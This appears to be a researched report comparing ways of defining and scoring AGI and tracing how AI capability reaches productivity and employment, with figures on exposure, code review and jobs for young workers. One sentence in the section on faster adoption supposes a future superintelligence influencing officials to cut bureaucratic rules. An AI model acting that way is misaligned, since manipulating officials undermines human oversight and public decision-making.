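Two of the profiled systems show why this helps. A Waymo robotaxi drives in city traffic without a person steering, and a mistake could kill someone, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could write about almost any subject, but on its own it could only reply to the user. It is hard to say which is closer to superintelligence, and knowing would be of little use to a regulator. The robotaxi needs road safety rules, while the chatbot's breadth makes its uses harder to foresee.

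According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that Google DeepMind's division of systems into narrow and general is too binary, and they propose five levels of generality. Alexa+, for example, can book tables, order pizza, control lights and answer questions. That makes it much broader than a chess program, but it isn't suited to running a research project. With only two categories, an analyst has to group it either with the chess program or with systems that could run such a project.

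### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported on a scale that OpenAI had shown its staff. It has five levels:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems as well as a highly educated person |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | Help to invent things |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an entire organization |

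According to Bloomberg, OpenAI's executives believed at the time that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

The scale is easy to remember, and its first three names follow the order in which OpenAI released its products. But it mixes different kinds of progress. Reasoners solve harder problems than chatbots, while agents act as well as answer. An organization's work differs mainly in size, and much of it is routine.

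Other systems have reached the levels in a different order. Alexa could take simple actions for a user, such as ordering a cab, long before it could hold a proper conversation. AlphaFold has helped scientists with original research, although it can't chat, plan a trip or run a business. An analyst could place it at Level 4 for its contribution to discovery or leave it off the scale because it doesn't meet Level 1.

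The word "agent" is also ambiguous. Lassiter and Bent found no widely accepted definition, and note that people use the word both for a system that merely calls a tool and for one that independently pursues a goal over many steps. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A loose reading of that definition covers an assistant that sets a reminder, while a strict one might exclude the agents at OpenAI that need an engineer's help halfway through a long task.

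### A proposed stage between narrow and general

In a May 2026 monograph, Kriuk argues that the usual scales lack a stage between narrow and general AI, which he calls artificial adaptive intelligence. He places a system there to the extent that it does well on a wide variety of tasks without people setting any of its hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are choices such as a model's size or how quickly it learns, and Kriuk also counts the prompt template.

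Kriuk describes four stages. Narrow systems need people to choose many hyperparameters, or settings. Automated systems use other programs to choose them, but people still have to set up those programs. Adaptive systems need no settings from people, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk admits that no system without hyperparameters exists yet.

Kriuk's proposal draws attention to the human work behind a seemingly independent product. But counting settings is a crude way to measure that work, since one bad choice of training data can do more harm than dozens of minor settings. Kriuk also makes goal-setting part of general intelligence, while Morris and colleagues deliberately keep the two separate. A system could do almost any intellectual job on request without choosing its own goals.

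### Scoring ten abilities

Researchers can also test a system's abilities one by one instead of placing it on a ladder. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Its standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, and its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well.

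Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into ten domains worth ten points each, so that a system with 100 points would count as AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
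| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, sound and music | 0 | 6 |
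| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point improvement came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored nothing. GPT-5 also received full marks in mathematics, which Morris and colleagues had listed as a weakness of chatbots two years earlier. Factual accuracy, the other weakness they gave as an example, remained a problem. Neither model scored any of the four points available for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

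Both models scored zero for storing new memories. An agent can work around this by keeping a long record in its context window or looking things up in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover a weakness. They argue that long context windows take a lot of computation and won't be enough for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also warn that people who mistake a workaround for the missing ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

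The score measures mental abilities, not economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it predicts how many jobs AI will automate, and they point out that the iPhone earns billions of dollars without being intelligent. They separately define several other kinds of AI, including one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and one that can do all AI research without people. Some of these could arrive before AGI, so a government that waited for a score of 100 before acting could miss a dangerous system.

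### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their total score can mislead. In their example, a system scores 90% overall but can't store any memories, a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight, because a high score in one can then make up for a zero in another. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories gets nine points out of a possible 20 for the two domains.

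A small example with invented scores shows what gets lost. Three systems take tests of five abilities, each marked out of 100:

| Ability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Reasoning | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Accurate recall | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Understanding speech | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Storing new memories | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

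A suits a company that needs a system to answer phone calls about its opening hours, because the job requires understanding speech well but not remembering callers. B is better for a year-long project conducted in writing, because it can remember decisions made months earlier. C is less impressive at most things but has no serious weakness. The average doesn't help the company choose, and neither does a level based on performance across most of the abilities, since A and B are equally strong on four out of five.

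Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to combine the scores. His formula, for n scores, is:

`overall score = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + sn^p) / n)^(1/p)`

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the n scores multiplied together. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which falls even further when one score is low. System C scores 70 whatever p is, while A and B fall from 70 to 55 to 34 as p goes from 1 to 0 to −1.

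Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with 58% on his ordinary average, which is one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

He is right that good spelling can't replace a missing memory, but his exact percentages depend on how he treats a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 16%. Using 1% for the missing memory would have given about 39%, and neither number has much to do with what GPT-5 can remember.

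Fourati also points out that his 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support because percentages on unrelated tests don't share a common unit. And even if his formula penalises imbalance correctly, it gives A and B the same score for every value of p, so readers need the separate scores to tell which of them can answer the phone.

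### Comparing AI with a sample of people

Google DeepMind has also moved towards profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*, proposes testing ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

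Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties overlaps with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues but gives more weight to how a system manages its work. For example, an agent that can't tell when a task is beyond its ability would score lower on metacognition. They leave speed off the list and would measure it separately, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

To test a system, researchers would give it many tasks for each faculty, kept private so that developers couldn't train on them. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. Finally, they would work out what percentage of those people the system outperformed on each faculty.

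The comparison with people matters because a raw score is hard to interpret. A system that remembers 60% of a long story might be doing better than nearly everyone or worse than most schoolchildren. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking good comparisons with people.

Their choice of comparison group also changes the standard. Levels of AGI compares a system's legal work with that of people who have legal skills, whereas the new sample would mostly be people who have never studied law. A system could beat the typical member of that sample in all ten faculties and still be worse than an average lawyer at drafting a contract.

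So far this is a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are still lacking for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Some of these are the abilities an agent would most need in a job that lasts months.

### One model, two scores

Burnell and colleagues also had to decide whether to test a language model on its own or with tools, stored notes and a scaffold. They prefer to test the whole system because that is what people use. The drawback is that a better scaffold can make the same model look more intelligent, much as a calculator can make a person look better at arithmetic.

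ARC-AGI-3 provided an example in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, based the test on researcher François Chollet's idea that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The test places a system in small, game-like environments without explaining the rules, which the system has to work out by acting. People can solve every environment, but the best AI model scored about half a percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

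On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (another name for a scaffold) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the change of software, not to an improvement in the model over time.

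Each score is useful. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, because they can all use the standard harness. A buyer might care more about 99.9% if the product comes with the better software. Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to suspect a capability contortion, in which clever handling of the context window makes up for poor memory. Under Burnell and colleagues' approach, the software is part of the system and deserves credit.

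Neither figure shows which stage GPT-6 Astra has reached. Morris and colleagues' scale depends on performance across most cognitive tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC tests under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth at most ten points out of 100. A model could score perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and still forget a customer's name by the following week. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation says it isn't claiming the model is AGI.

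### Four systems on the main scales

The next table applies the scales to four cases. Only the older Alexa's performance level comes from Morris and colleagues. The other placements are judgements, and an informed reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| System | Levels of AGI | Google DeepMind's autonomy scale | OpenAI's levels | Profile of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Alexa | Competent Narrow AI | 1: Tool | Below Level 1, apart from simple actions | Good at recognising commands, with almost no reasoning or learning |
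| Siri AI | Emerging AGI | 2: Consultant | Level 1, with some Level 3 actions on the phone | Good at finding personal information, weak on tasks that involve other companies |
| A leading agent of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra with a coding scaffold | Between Emerging and Competent AGI | Up to 4: Expert in software, lower elsewhere | Level 3, with early signs of Level 4 | Strong in mathematics, coding and reasoning, weak in lasting memory |
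| Hypothetical superintelligence | Superhuman, general | Any level its owners choose, if they can control it | Able to do Level 5 work | Above the best humans in every ability |

Siri AI belongs among the general systems because its language model can handle requests that no developer foresaw. It falls short of the Competent level because reviewers saw it fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a restaurant. It ranks as a Consultant on the autonomy scale because it usually waits for a request and often checks with the user before acting.

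The leading agent is the hardest to place. It can do research tasks that would take a skilled person days, which suggests at least Competent performance in that field. But as the OSWorld 2.0 results showed, agents in general were much weaker at operating ordinary office software through the screen. Whether such an agent is a Competent AGI depends largely on how many tasks count as "most" and how much weight office work gets relative to programming.

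OpenAI's Level 4 has a similar problem. The company's "automated research intern" has reached it if helping with research is enough, but the evidence is much weaker if an innovator has to come up with the important idea itself.

The scales become less useful at the top. The ten-domain score can't exceed 100%, the level of a highly proficient adult, so a superintelligence would score the same as that adult. A system could also reach OpenAI's Level 5 without being superintelligent, because most organizations are made up of people with ordinary abilities.

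### Who decides what counts as AGI

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that more test results won't end the dispute about AGI, because the definitions count different things. As an example, he takes the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five types of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

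| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on selected tasks | "Better than people at many tasks" | Yes, if the tasks are varied enough |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work | Impossible to tell without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale | Levels of AGI | No, the systems are only Emerging AGI |
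| A full range of human abilities | The ten-domain score | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Learning new skills efficiently | Chollet's ARC-AGI tests | No |

The claim sounds convincing, he argues, because it combines an easy test with a demanding comparison. An educated adult can do more than beat a machine at selected tasks. She can also remember last week's meeting, an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Anyone who picks the tasks after seeing what a system does well can make almost any system look human.

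The verdicts may already be out of date. Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition as evidence that AI was poor at learning new skills. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the newer ARC-AGI-3, even without the more favourable harness, makes that claim much harder to defend. However, he limits his verdicts to the evidence in his sources, and the disagreement between definitions doesn't depend on any particular score.

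He also criticises the individual scales, noting that Levels of AGI has no finished test and does not make clear how to translate performance into percentiles. Morris and colleagues could reply that they left out a test on purpose. They wanted researchers from many institutions and disciplines to help design one, and argued that it would constantly need new tasks. That is a fair defence of a 2023 proposal, but until such a test exists, two experts can put the same system at different levels without either being wrong.

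He objects to the ten-domain score because tests that work for people may not measure the same thing in machines. When a person repeats a long list of numbers, psychologists learn something about her memory. They learn much less when a language model does it, because the model can copy the list from its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by checking for workarounds and testing many narrow abilities instead of a few broad ones. They also concede that other weightings would be reasonable. They let anyone grade a system by hand, but two graders may reach different totals.

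Aguilera Briones is most concerned about who controls the definition: who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who can certify that a system has passed, and who can change the rules afterwards. These questions can have financial consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit. Whether a company met that definition would depend on its pricing and sales as well as on what its system could do.

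Google DeepMind builds AI systems and proposes ways to grade them, which creates a conflict of interest. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat the conflict as proof that DeepMind's scale is biased, and DeepMind's researchers placed the company's own chatbot, Bard, on the same low level as its rivals. Burnell and colleagues have since called for independent experts to check both the tests and the results. This would address much of Aguilera Briones's concern about certification, though DeepMind would still have written the list of abilities.

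His own method has a similar weakness. He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that independent raters still need to check whether they get the same results. He also designed the criteria only to settle publicly whether a system counts as AGI. A forecaster might prefer a measure with a long, steady trend, and a safety regulator might accept false alarms to get an early warning.

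Many practical decisions don't require settling the question. Burnell and colleagues write that tests of general abilities can't replace tests of the actual work a system will do. A shop owner who wants an agent to issue refunds should find out how often it refunds the right customer the right amount, whatever level of AGI its maker claims.

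## How AI capability reaches output and jobs

AI capability reaches output and jobs in five steps: a model can do a task, a product does it reliably, a firm adopts the product, the firm reorganises its work, and output or employment changes. Progress at one step is a poor predictor of how soon the next will follow. For example, an agent that refunds the right customer the right amount in every test can't affect employment until a business lets it issue refunds.

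### From a test score to the payroll

A hypothetical furniture shop employs 50 people to answer customers' questions. In a test, a language model answers 80% of those questions well. A software company turns the model into a product by connecting it to the shop's orders and preventing it from promising refunds that the shop doesn't give. The product is reliable on half of the questions. The managers are nervous, so they let it answer only questions about deliveries, which make up 30% of the total. Those were the quickest to answer and took only 15% of the staff's time. The product therefore takes over 15% of the work, equivalent to seven or eight of the 50 jobs, although the model answered 80% of the questions well in the test.

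The shop then has to decide how to use the time saved. If the staff use it to phone customers whose sofas are late, service improves and employment stays the same. Alternatively, the shop could cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If 15 people leave in a normal year, it needs to replace only about half of them. If many employers did this, national statistics would show fewer people starting such jobs but no rise in layoffs. The shop would also need a new way to train recruits, who used to learn the job by answering questions about deliveries.

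### Why the later steps could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI would transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides this process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | Evidence | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
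| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of people working with and without the product | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

A model can pass the bar exam without being a useful legal product because, as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

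Adoption takes longer than deployment because people have to change their habits. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after it added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

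Reorganising work can be slower still. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Roots of Progress explains that they had to give each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory to suit the flow of materials. Institutions can also delay a technology, even when everyone can see the harm in waiting. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

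The risk of serious mistakes also limits how fast AI can learn. Developers needed experience on real roads to improve self-driving cars, but they could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer, so development took over two decades.

Even an AI that is better at the main task may not replace the people who do it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that radiology is projected to grow for decades, though apparently not because radiologists have any known ability that AI can't match. He suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

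Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have gradual effects even if it improves rapidly. In his summary of their essay, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) stresses that methods, applications and adoption each move at their own speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases are better evidence that adoption is slow than that it takes decades. Electrification meant buying motors and rebuilding factories, whereas the furniture shop can add an AI service to its website without changing its building. Barriers to adoption can also fall quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to thinking automatically.

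### The case for faster adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because each tool requires meetings, money and training. Meanwhile, doctors began asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for their hospitals. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

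The forecasters care most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can adopt new ones almost immediately. If that leads to superintelligence, they could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to reduce bureaucratic requirements. The forecasters also reject the view that the two decades spent on self-driving cars show a fixed limit on how quickly AI can reach practical use. They attribute the delay to the amount of data AI needed, which could fall, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months.

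Narayanan and Kapoor answer that high usage figures often reflect undemanding uses. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below 76%, presumably because the surveys asked different questions or reached different doctors. Either way, a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT has adopted AI, but the hospital still employs the same number of doctors.

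The two sides disagree most about whether a more capable AI could remove barriers outside itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say it couldn't do so by improving its own design, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's argument about red tape depends on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so present data can't test it. Its argument about bold adopters doesn't depend on superintelligence. A shop that uses AI to answer customers faster and more cheaply can take business from its rivals, which then have to adopt AI too. An air traffic control agency has no rivals, so adoption could take decades in aviation but only a few years in customer service. AI can also affect security and public opinion without any employer adopting it.

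### How researchers score exposure

Economists can estimate a job's exposure, meaning how much of it AI could affect, before any employer uses the technology. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) scores the exposure of each US occupation four times, once each for pre-generative machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and agents.

Dominski and colleagues started with O\*NET, a database that lists 19,281 tasks across nearly 900 occupations. Many of these tasks mix different kinds of work. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes collecting documents, calculating income and talking to the client. They therefore had a language model split the tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each one's share of the task's time.

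Three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then answered three questions about every subtask at every stage. How much of the time could AI save? Could AI finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person? Would a person keep an advantage because the work requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement? Here is how the answers might look for a tax return at the agent stage, with invented ratings:

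| Subtask | Share of time | Time saved | AI can finish it alone | Person keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | 30% | 40% | No | No |
| Calculating and entering figures | 50% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Talking to the client and authorising the return | 20% | 10% | No | Yes |

Weighted by time, AI saves 54% of the work (A), can finish 50% of it alone (B) and leaves people an advantage in 20% (C). The exposure score is:

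`exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3 = (54 + 50 + 80) / 3 ≈ 61`

Dominski and colleagues average the three models' scores for each task. They then average these scores across each occupation's tasks, giving more weight to tasks that more of its workers report doing.

The table shows the results by stage. The dates mark when Dominski and colleagues judge that people began to use each kind of AI widely at work. The last column gives the correlation, across 141 occupations, between the scores and the share of workers who say they use generative AI in their jobs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

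| Stage | In wide use from | Average exposure | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | Baseline | 12 | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | March 2023 | 27 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | January 2025 | 36 | 0.57 |
| Agents | January 2026 | 45 | 0.57 |

The share of tasks with an exposure score of at least 50 rose from 8% for chatbots to 41% for agents. Between the first stage and the last, exposure rose by 65 points for computer programmers and 58 for medical transcriptionists, but only 9 for dishwashers. The change in an occupation's score predicts reported use better than the score itself. Its correlation with reported use is 0.71, so it accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations.

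Under the formula, a task scores 33 even if AI saves no time on it, as long as the ratings show no human advantage, so an average of 45 doesn't mean that AI could do 45% of the country's work. The three models' estimates of how much agents added also differ. OpenAI's model gave the highest scores at the first stage and the lowest at the last, while Anthropic's did the reverse. Their ratings match much more closely on which occupations are the most exposed, so the ranking is more dependable than the scores themselves.

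### From saved costs to productivity

A simple formula turns savings on particular tasks into an estimate for the whole economy:

`productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average cost saving`

According to Narayanan's talk, for example, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, and hours stand in for costs, the gain is between 0.125% (0.005 × 0.25) and 0.875% (0.035 × 0.25), which matches Narayanan's figures for labour productivity.

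The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying these two figures gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the whole decade.

That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on early evidence about chatbots and similar tools. Agents could increase both the share of costs affected and the savings on those costs. They can attempt long tasks that a chatbot could only advise on, and completing a task alone saves more than helping a person with it. If AI affected 15% of costs and saved 30% of them, the gain would be 4.5%, nearly seven times Acemoglu's figure. Those percentages are only illustrative. They can't be estimated from exposure scores, which don't show which tasks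 firms will find worth handing over.

The formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less accurate as the savings grow. It leaves out new products and any help that AI gives to research, which could make the true gain larger. But it is easy to overestimate the savings by forgetting the cost of running agents and checking their work.

### Where the gains thin out

Business data show a much smaller change than the exposure scores. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace of half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. But a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and employees can use AI even when their employer has no plan for it. In the survey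 that Dominski and colleagues use, the share of workers who said they used generative AI at work averaged 45% across occupations.

Adopting AI doesn't necessarily raise a firm's profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%, even though more large companies were expanding their use of agents. If agents were already raising profits widely, that share should have risen, although it wouldn't reflect larger gains at companies that already reported an effect, such as an increase from 1% to 5% of profit.

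Software is a good field for studying how AI capability reaches output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their work.

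*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 and include logs of who used AI tools and when.

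The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate, based on the difference, is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The gain was small at first and grew as developers used the tools more.

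Because this design compares each developer with her own past, it can rule out that AI users were better programmers to begin with. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so developers may have started using AI just as they became busier or more ambitious. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

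The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. At least one human reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

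Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That measure would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. Over nine months, the company's bill for one of its AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Other firms will probably gain less, because this company set no limits on spending and encouraged experiments, which he and his colleagues regard as unusually favourable conditions for AI.

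The shortage of reviewers extends beyond one company. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular public software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without commenting.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Evidence on employment is harder to interpret, because researchers can see who has a job but usually not whether the employer uses AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap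 for young workers has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025.

The 19% is the gap in young workers' employment between exposed and less-exposed occupations, not the share of jobs AI has destroyed. If employment of young workers in less-exposed occupations grew from 100 to 105, a 19% gap would put the exposed occupations at 85, so part of the gap would come from growth elsewhere. Payroll records are good for identifying such a gap because they cover many people and don't rely on memory. They can't show that AI caused it, since exposed occupations differ from others in many ways.

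Economists at Google, for example, blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Rates rose sharply from 2022, and the technology industry began to shrink around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies that stop expanding often stop hiring beginners first, which would produce a similar pattern even if AI had no effect.

The timing of a hiring decline in another study gives this objection some support. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses administrative records to compare combinations of industry and state. In the 20% most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring began to fall immediately. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so either employers were anticipating what AI would do or something else had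 also changed.

Dominski and colleagues examine whether employment changed differently in occupations whose exposure rose more. They compare employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, using the Current Population Survey, which samples about 60,000 US households a month. They adjust for each occupation's mix of age, education, sex, race and region, and express the results per 12 points of additional exposure, roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computer job.

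| Group | Change in number of workers per 12 points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −2% | No |
| Under 30 | −8% | Yes |
| Under 30 without a degree | −10% | Yes |
| Under 30 with a degree | −3% | No |
| Graduates aged 30 to 49 | +4% | Yes |

The estimate for all workers is too imprecise to rule out a modest decline in total employment. It is also close to what the fall among young workers would produce by itself, since they are about a quarter of the workforce.

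Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a dismissed customer service worker would count as unemployed in that occupation, but a school leaver who never got such a job would not. As in the furniture shop, employers seem to have hired fewer beginners and kept the staff they had. Among graduates of all ages in exposed occupations, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point, even though more graduates aged 30 to 49 were working in them.

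Office and administrative support accounts for 42% of the estimated decline in employment among young workers, although only 13% of them work there. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 2%, even though their exposure rose the most. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations such as nursing, where exposure rose less than average and employment of young workers held up or grew. As with the payroll data, part of the apparent loss in exposed jobs reflects growth in less exposed ones.

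The stages of AI are harder to tell apart in the employment data than in the exposure scores. A method that uses every quarter from 2023 puts the fall in young workers' employment at about 3% before reasoning models came into wide use and 4% afterwards, and only the second figure is clearly different from zero. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 show falls of 3% to 5%, and those ending in 2026 show falls of about 8%. The larger fall fits the arrival of agents, but the data cover only two quarters of the agent stage. The estimate also jumped from 3% to 8% in one quarter, which is faster than firms usually reorganise, so chance variation in the survey may explain some of it.

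Dominski and colleagues checked several rival explanations. The same comparison across the years before ChatGPT shows almost no decline among young workers, which makes a long-standing trend unlikely. The decline also remains when they leave out computer occupations, so the slump in the technology industry can't explain most of it. Their exposure ratings came from 2026 models, whose training data might have included what had happened to these jobs, so they repeated the analysis with two exposure measures from 2023 and found slightly larger declines.

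### Remote work and graduate unemployment

Remote work is a more serious alternative to AI as an explanation. Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home, so employers may prefer experienced workers, and many occupations exposed to AI are easy to do remotely. Dominski and colleagues report that Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimate that remote work explains about two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, and that Lambert and Schindler (2026) found almost no link between AI exposure and employment after accounting for remote work.

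In their own data, the link weakens but doesn't disappear after adjusting for remote work. The decline among young workers is still nearly 8% after adjusting for how much remote work increased in each occupation between 2023 and 2026. Also adjusting for how common remote work was at the start reduces the decline to between 4% and 5%, with only weak evidence that it differs from zero. Occupations that are easy to do from home are often also easy for AI, so comparing occupations can't fully separate the two effects. At least half of the estimate remains in every version, which suggests that remote work doesn't explain all of the decline.

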